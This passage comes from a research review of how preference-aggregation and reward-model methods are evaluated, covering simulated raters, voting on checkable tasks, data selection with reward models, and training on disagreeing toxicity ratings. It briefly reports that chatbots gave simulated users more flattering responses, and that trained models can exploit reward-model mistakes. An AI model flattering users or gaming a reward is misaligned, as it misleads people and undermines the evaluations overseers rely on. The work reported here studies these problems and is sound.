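| Identifies the participant's favourite | 68.8% | 40.1% | 32.3% | 25% |
| Average Kendall's tau with the participant's ranking | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Ranks the chatbot in the first position best | 24.1% | 33.8% | 44.9% | 25% |
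| Ranks the chatbot in the last position best | 28.6% | 15.0% | 7.2% | 25% |

For the participants, the first two rows compare their rankings with their own ratings from the same session, which gives a rough upper limit for a simulated rater. The last two rows show that GPT-4o strongly favoured whichever chatbot came first in its input. Because the researchers randomised the order, this bias largely cancelled out in the overall ranking.

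Simulated users also chose more generic topics than real users did, such as remote work and universal basic income, and only real users raised some politically sensitive subjects, such as abortion. Simulated users were more alike than real users. If their preferences are likewise too similar, a simulation will underestimate how much is lost by averaging them.

The chatbots gave simulated users more opinionated and more flattering responses than they gave people. A method could therefore win in a simulation partly because simulated users draw out different responses than people would.

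Kirk and colleagues note that they tested a widely used but fairly basic way of simulating people, and that newer simulators are trained on real users' behaviour. The newer simulators might produce rankings closer to human ones, but checking this would again require people to judge the same methods.

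## Tests by outcome: checkable answers, selected data and trained models

If a question has an answer that anyone can verify, researchers can compare aggregation methods without treating anybody's ratings as correct. They can also test how well a method serves its purpose by examining the data it selects or the model a developer trains with it.

### Voting on questions with a known answer

Mao, Procaccia and Chen (2013), in *Better Human Computation Through Principled Voting*, paid workers on Mechanical Turk ten cents to put four items in order. In one task, workers ordered sliding puzzles, each with eight numbered tiles and a gap on a 3 × 3 board, by the minimum number of moves needed to solve each one. The true numbers came from a search algorithm. In the other task, workers ordered four pictures by the number of dots, and each picture had too many dots to count easily.

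The researchers could adjust the difficulty of both tasks. The puzzles in a set were always three moves apart, for example 7, 10, 13 and 16 moves from the solution, and sets that needed more moves were harder to order. For the dot task, the researchers varied how much the pictures differed. Workers put very different amounts of effort into the puzzles, but extra effort made little difference on the dot task. The Guide to Experiments in COMSOC entry for this work, *Better Human Computation Through Principled Voting*, lists 40 instances of the dot task with about 20 voters each.

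Mao and colleagues compared the Borda count and the Kemeny–Young rule, or Kemeny's rule for short, with three other ways of combining the rankings:

- Plurality counts only first places.
- Maximin ranks each item by its worst head-to-head result.
- The Thurstone model estimates a hidden quality for each item, assuming that voters' errors follow a normal distribution.

Theory gives some reason to expect Kemeny's rule to do well. In the 18th century, the Marquis de Condorcet proposed a model in which a voter orders each pair correctly with the same probability, above one half. Under this model, Kemeny's ranking is the most likely to be true. The researchers first simulated 100,000 sets of ten votes at each level of noise, using Condorcet's model and then Thurstone's. Plurality was consistently worst at finding the best item. Among the simple rules, the Borda count was almost always the best,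 though Kemeny's rule did slightly better when the probability in Condorcet's model was above 0.6.

Mao and colleagues report that, with real voters, methods that are ideal under the common models of error can do badly. They also report that plurality, which a researcher relying on the simulations would have rejected, compares well with more elaborate rules.

An invented example shows how real errors can make the predictions fail. Suppose W, the puzzle closest to its solution, looks badly scrambled. Six of ten voters rank the puzzles correctly as W, X, Y, Z, but the other four, misled by W's appearance, rank them X, Y, Z, W. Plurality picks W by six votes to four. The Borda count picks X by 24 points to 18, because four voters put W last. Condorcet's model makes this pattern very unlikely, because it includes no misleading feature that could lead several voters to make the same mistake.

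Even when the correct answer is known, the comparison depends on how errors are counted. In the simulations, maximin did poorly when the researchers counted mistakes in the whole ranking, but plurality clearly did worst when they counted only how often a rule missed the best item. Each task also has a single dimension, so the results show how well the rules combine different raters' judgments but not how much weight correctness should have relative to coherence.

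### From speed to "humanness"

Some sets of dimensions include both checkable and uncheckable qualities. In *AlignDiff*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robots to move in whatever style a user requests. Annotators watched pairs of videos and said which robot was faster, which took longer strides and which moved more like a human. A model based on Bradley–Terry turned these comparisons into a strength between 0 and 1 on each dimension. A second model then planned movements with the requested strengths.

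The robots move in a physics simulator, which tracks the position of every part of their bodies. A researcher can therefore calculate a robot's speed or height and check whether the annotators' comparisons were right. No such calculation exists for humanness, which Dong and colleagues say people can judge only by intuition.

Good results on speed would not validate the annotators' ratings of humanness, because annotators who judge speed accurately may still have different ideas of what moving like a human means. One might look for an upright posture and another for a natural swing of the arms. Good results would still show that they watched the videos and understood the form, and poor results would be a reason to exclude them.

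The best aggregation method can differ between the two dimensions for the same reason. Suppose seven of ten annotators judge humanness by posture and three judge it by the arms. A method that gives less weight to annotators who often disagree with the majority will probably improve the speed scores, because on speed they are usually wrong. On humanness, the same method will discount the three annotators who judge by the arms. Choosing the method by its accuracy on speed would bias the humanness scores toward posture.

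Even for speed, the simulator's measurement may not match what users mean. A short robot taking rapid steps may look faster than a tall one that covers more ground. If users want a robot that looks fast, the annotators are a better reference standard than the simulator. Dong and colleagues used human comparisons for speed too, and report that these comparisons helped the model produce more distinct behaviours.

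The same division applies to chatbot responses. Researchers can check a date or a sum, so they can test how well raters and aggregation methods detect such errors. That test provides little evidence about whether a reply has the right amount of detail or is sensitive enough.

### Selecting responses across prompts

A developer who wants to train on only the best third of a large dataset has to compare responses to different prompts. Most reward model benchmarks don't test this, because they compare responses to the same prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski designed their Poolwise procedure to test it. The procedure ranks all the responses in a pool by a reward model's scores, keeps the top 30%, and reports their average quality by a separate standard, such as human helpfulness ratings.

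A reward model can rank the responses to each prompt correctly and still select the wrong responses across prompts. Suppose the responses to one prompt have ratings of 4 and 3, and the responses to another have ratings of 1 and 0. A model that gives the better response to each prompt a score of 1 and the worse one a score of 0 orders both pairs correctly. If the developer keeps the two responses with the highest scores, they will be those rated 4 and 1, which average 2.5. The best two, rated 4 and 3, average 3.5.

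To test whether training can teach this skill, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split a reward model's error on each prompt into two parts. If r is the model's score for a response, h is the human rating and e = r − h, then for a prompt with n responses

(1/n) Σⱼ eⱼ² = (1/n) Σⱼ (eⱼ − ē)² + (r̄ − h̄)²

where a bar marks the average over the prompt's responses. The first term on the right measures errors in the differences between responses to the same prompt. The second measures how far the model's average score for the prompt is from the average rating.

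They trained one version of a model on both terms and another on the first term alone. For a third version, they kept both terms but shuffled the average ratings between prompts, so that these averages carried no useful information. All versions learned from 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four responses each, and the test used 1,123 other prompts. These are the results for models with 1.7 billion parameters, averaged over five training runs:

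| Selection by | Pairs ordered correctly within prompts | Average helpfulness of the selected set (0–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained with correct prompt averages | 0.753 | 3.35 |
| Model trained with shuffled averages | 0.747 | 3.23 |
| Model trained without averages | 0.761 | 3.23 |
| Random choice | – | 2.85 |
| The ratings themselves | – | 3.81 |

The model trained without averages was the most accurate at comparing responses to the same prompt, but the set it selected was rated 0.118 points lower than the set selected by the model trained with correct averages. Its improvement over random choice was about a quarter smaller. Nothing in its training indicated which prompts had generally good responses, so its scores could not be reliably compared across prompts. The model trained with correct averages selected the better set in all five runs, and also at the smaller size of 0.6 billion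 parameters, where the gap was 0.095 points.

The difference in accuracy is tiny, and the most accurate model does not always select worse. When the researchers trained similar models on HelpSteer2, the one with correct averages did best on both measures. They also trained a standard Bradley–Terry model on the same pairs. It was only slightly less accurate within prompts than the model with correct averages (0.668 against 0.681, a difference that could be chance), but the set it selected across prompts was clearly worse, rated 0.18 points lower. A researcher using only pairwise accuracy would have had little reason to prefer either method.

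These experiments still use human ratings as the reference standard, so a model that learned the habits of HelpSteer's raters, such as scoring responses to certain kinds of prompts generously, would appear to select better responses.

### Ratings, content recall and automatic checks

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested selection against two standards other than helpfulness ratings. The first, RoSE, is a collection of news summaries in which human annotators marked whether each summary contains particular facts, so it measures the share of the relevant content that a summary includes. The second, IFEval, consists of prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length. It measures whether a response follows all the instructions in its prompt.

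They did not repeat the training experiment on these datasets. Instead, they took six published reward models and removed information about prompts from their scores. For each prompt, they had two other language models write reference responses, scored them with the reward model, and subtracted their average from the scores of the candidates. This leaves the order of responses to the same prompt unchanged, so within-prompt accuracy stays exactly the same. The table shows how the average quality of the selected 30% changed:

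| Reward model | HelpSteer helpfulness (0–4) | RoSE content recall (0–1) | IFEval compliance (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3-8B) | −0.333 | −0.025 | −0.096 |
| Skywork-Reward (Llama-3.1-8B) | −0.264 | −0.052 | −0.087 |
| URM | −0.150 | −0.024 | −0.101 |
| Tulu 3 | −0.148 | −0.007 | −0.095 |
| ArmoRM | −0.128 | +0.003 | −0.059 |
| DPA | −0.066 | −0.009 | −0.107 |

Quality fell in 17 of the 18 cases, although two of the six changes on RoSE are too small to distinguish from zero. IFEval uses a program to score responses, so a general impression of a response can't affect the score. The agreement between its results and HelpSteer's therefore makes it unlikely that the loss on HelpSteer is due only to the raters.

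The standards give less consistent results on which reward model depends most on information about prompts. DPA lost the least on HelpSteer but the most on IFEval. Across the six models, the losses on HelpSteer have a rank correlation of 0.77 with those on RoSE and −0.14 with those on IFEval. Six models are too few to establish either figure, and the IFEval losses are so uncertain that their order could be due to chance. Even so, a researcher choosing a model could end up with a different one under each standard.

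Each of the two outside standards measures something narrower than helpfulness. A summary can include all the relevant facts and still be badly written or contain invented claims, and a response can have the required number of words and still be useless. The datasets also contain different tasks and responses, so the differences between columns do not show the effect of the standard alone.

On HelpSteer, the researchers separated two reasons why the models' selections fell short of the best possible set. Choosing a better mix of prompts, while keeping each model's ranking of responses within prompts, could have added 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the rankings within prompts would then have added only 0.04 to 0.06. Common benchmarks measure how well a model ranks responses within a prompt. The gain from a better mix of prompts is somewhat inflated, because the ideal mix benefits from ratings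 that are high by chance, including those that another rater would not repeat.

A set with a higher average may also contain easier prompts. In IFEval, all six responses passed the strict check for 218 of the 541 prompts. These prompts supply 1,308 passing responses, more than enough to fill the 974 places in the selected set. A reward model could therefore get a perfect result by recognising easy prompts, without being able to tell a good response from a bad one. Such a set might not be good training data, since a model may have little to learn from prompts it already handles well.

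### From a selected set to a trained model

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski made a preliminary attempt to answer that question. They selected 30% of a training pool by the original scores and 30% by the scores with prompt averages removed. The two sets shared a little under half of their contents. The researchers then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each set and had two LLM judges compare the results.

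The trained models won only 50% to 51% of comparisons with the model they started from, and neither had a clear advantage over the other. Since training made so little difference, this test could hardly show which data was better. The judges were also unreliable. When the researchers swapped the order of the two responses, one judge picked the same response 22% to 27% of the time and the other only 8% to 12%. Judges choosing at random would have done so half the time. The researchers conclude that the test shows neither a difference nor equivalence.

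It is therefore unclear whether a gain of 0.1 rating points in the selected data leads to a better model. Similarly, the model with the highest benchmark score may not select the best data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared nine reward models and LLM judges, and the one with the highest accuracy on RewardBench selected a set rated 0.04 to 0.09 points below the best. They also tried choosing a model by testing its selections on half of the prompts. On the other half, the model chosen this way selected a set rated 0.040 points higher than the model chosen by within-prompt accuracy did.

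That advantage disappeared when the researchers dropped the 57 prompts whose four responses all had the same rating. These prompts have no pairs to order, so they don't count toward pairwise accuracy, but a developer still has to decide whether to keep their responses.

Predicting a trained model's quality from a benchmark score is harder still. A benchmark tests a reward model on existing responses, but training generates new ones that can exploit the reward model's mistakes, as happened in the AlpacaFarm experiments. Two reward models could have the same accuracy even though one makes mistakes that are easier to exploit, and only training a model with each would reveal the difference.

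### Training on disagreement

A larger study, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), trained models on ratings prepared in different ways to compare those methods. It collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses on five dimensions: toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity and openness, stereotypical bias, and helpfulness. The prompts all concerned gender, and the responses came from a model without safety training, so many of them were offensive.

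About three people rated each response, and on average they disagreed on at least one point of the five-point scale in 85% of cases. Ali and colleagues prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and used each version to fine-tune seven language models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the trained models' responses from 0 to 1:

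| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| Mean rating, rounded to the nearest step | −0.229 |
| Most common rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than taking the most common one. The researchers conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that majority votes suppress minority views. But averaging the ratings, which also reduces them to a single number, did about as well as keeping them all. The result therefore supports using more of the information in the ratings than a majority vote does, but it does not show that a model must learn from the disagreement itself.

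Random tie-breaking may be a simpler explanation for the poor result for the most common rating. When ratings tied for most common, as when three people give 1, 3 and 5, the researchers picked one at random. With two raters who disagree, this amounts to picking one rater at random, which would explain why the results for these two versions are so close. The mean uses all the ratings and needs no tie-break.

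The versions also differ in size. The first has 5,475 toxicity ratings, while the versions with one rating per response have at most 1,761. If raters agreed fully on about 15% of responses, the last version had only about 260 ratings. Its weak result could come from the lack of data rather than the absence of disagreement.

Ali and colleagues also tested simpler rating scales. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with the full five-point scale, 0.225 with a three-point version and 0.198 with a binary version. They describe the five-point scale as 22% more effective than the binary one. However, they created both shorter scales by converting the five-point ratings, and they discarded neutral ratings for the binary version. The comparison therefore shows the effect of discarding information after collecting it. People might rate differently if they saw only two options.

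Another experiment trained a model on both toxicity and emotional awareness. This reduced toxicity by 0.159, compared with 0.243 for training on toxicity alone. Emotional awareness improved by 0.084 with the combined training and 0.068 with toxicity alone, which was not a significant difference. The model trained on toxicity alone was better on one measure and about equal on the other, so the two models can be compared on these measures without choosing weights. However, the researchers did not score the trained models' helpfulness, and a model can become less toxic by giving bland replies.

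### Who scores the trained model

All of these results use GPT-4o-mini's scores as the reference standard in place of the human ratings, and those scores have biases of their own. This is somewhat better than testing on the original ratings, because GPT-4o-mini did not supply the training data and does not share the raters' random errors. But its scores can still favour one way of preparing the ratings if that version happens to produce the kind of response it overrates.

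The researchers checked GPT-4o-mini against two human experts on 50 responses and found 85% agreement. With so few responses, the true figure could plausibly be between 75% and 95%. The check supports the finding that training greatly reduced toxicity, but it is much weaker evidence for small differences between models.

This matters most when Ali and colleagues compare groups of raters. They trained separate models on feedback from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants:

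| Comparison | Dimension | Difference in GPT-4o-mini's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Women's feedback minus men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals' feedback minus conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White participants' feedback minus Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

The groups had applied different standards to the original responses. The odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 27% greater for conservatives than for liberals, and 44% greater for Black participants than for White participants. Conservatives might therefore rate a model trained on their feedback as more emotionally aware than GPT-4o-mini rates it. The table shows that feedback from different groups produces different models, but not that one group's feedback produces better ones.

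Ali and colleagues also tested the trained models on MMLU, a set of general-knowledge questions with known answers. These scores do not depend on anyone's idea of toxicity, but the researchers point out that they also do not measure what the training was meant to change. A fair comparison of the groups' models would require members of each group to rate all the trained models without knowing which was which. Ali and colleagues could then have reported whether each group preferred the model trained on its own feedback, instead of relying on a single score for everyone. The PRISM-X researchers came closer to such a comparison by inviting the original participants back to judge the chatbots.
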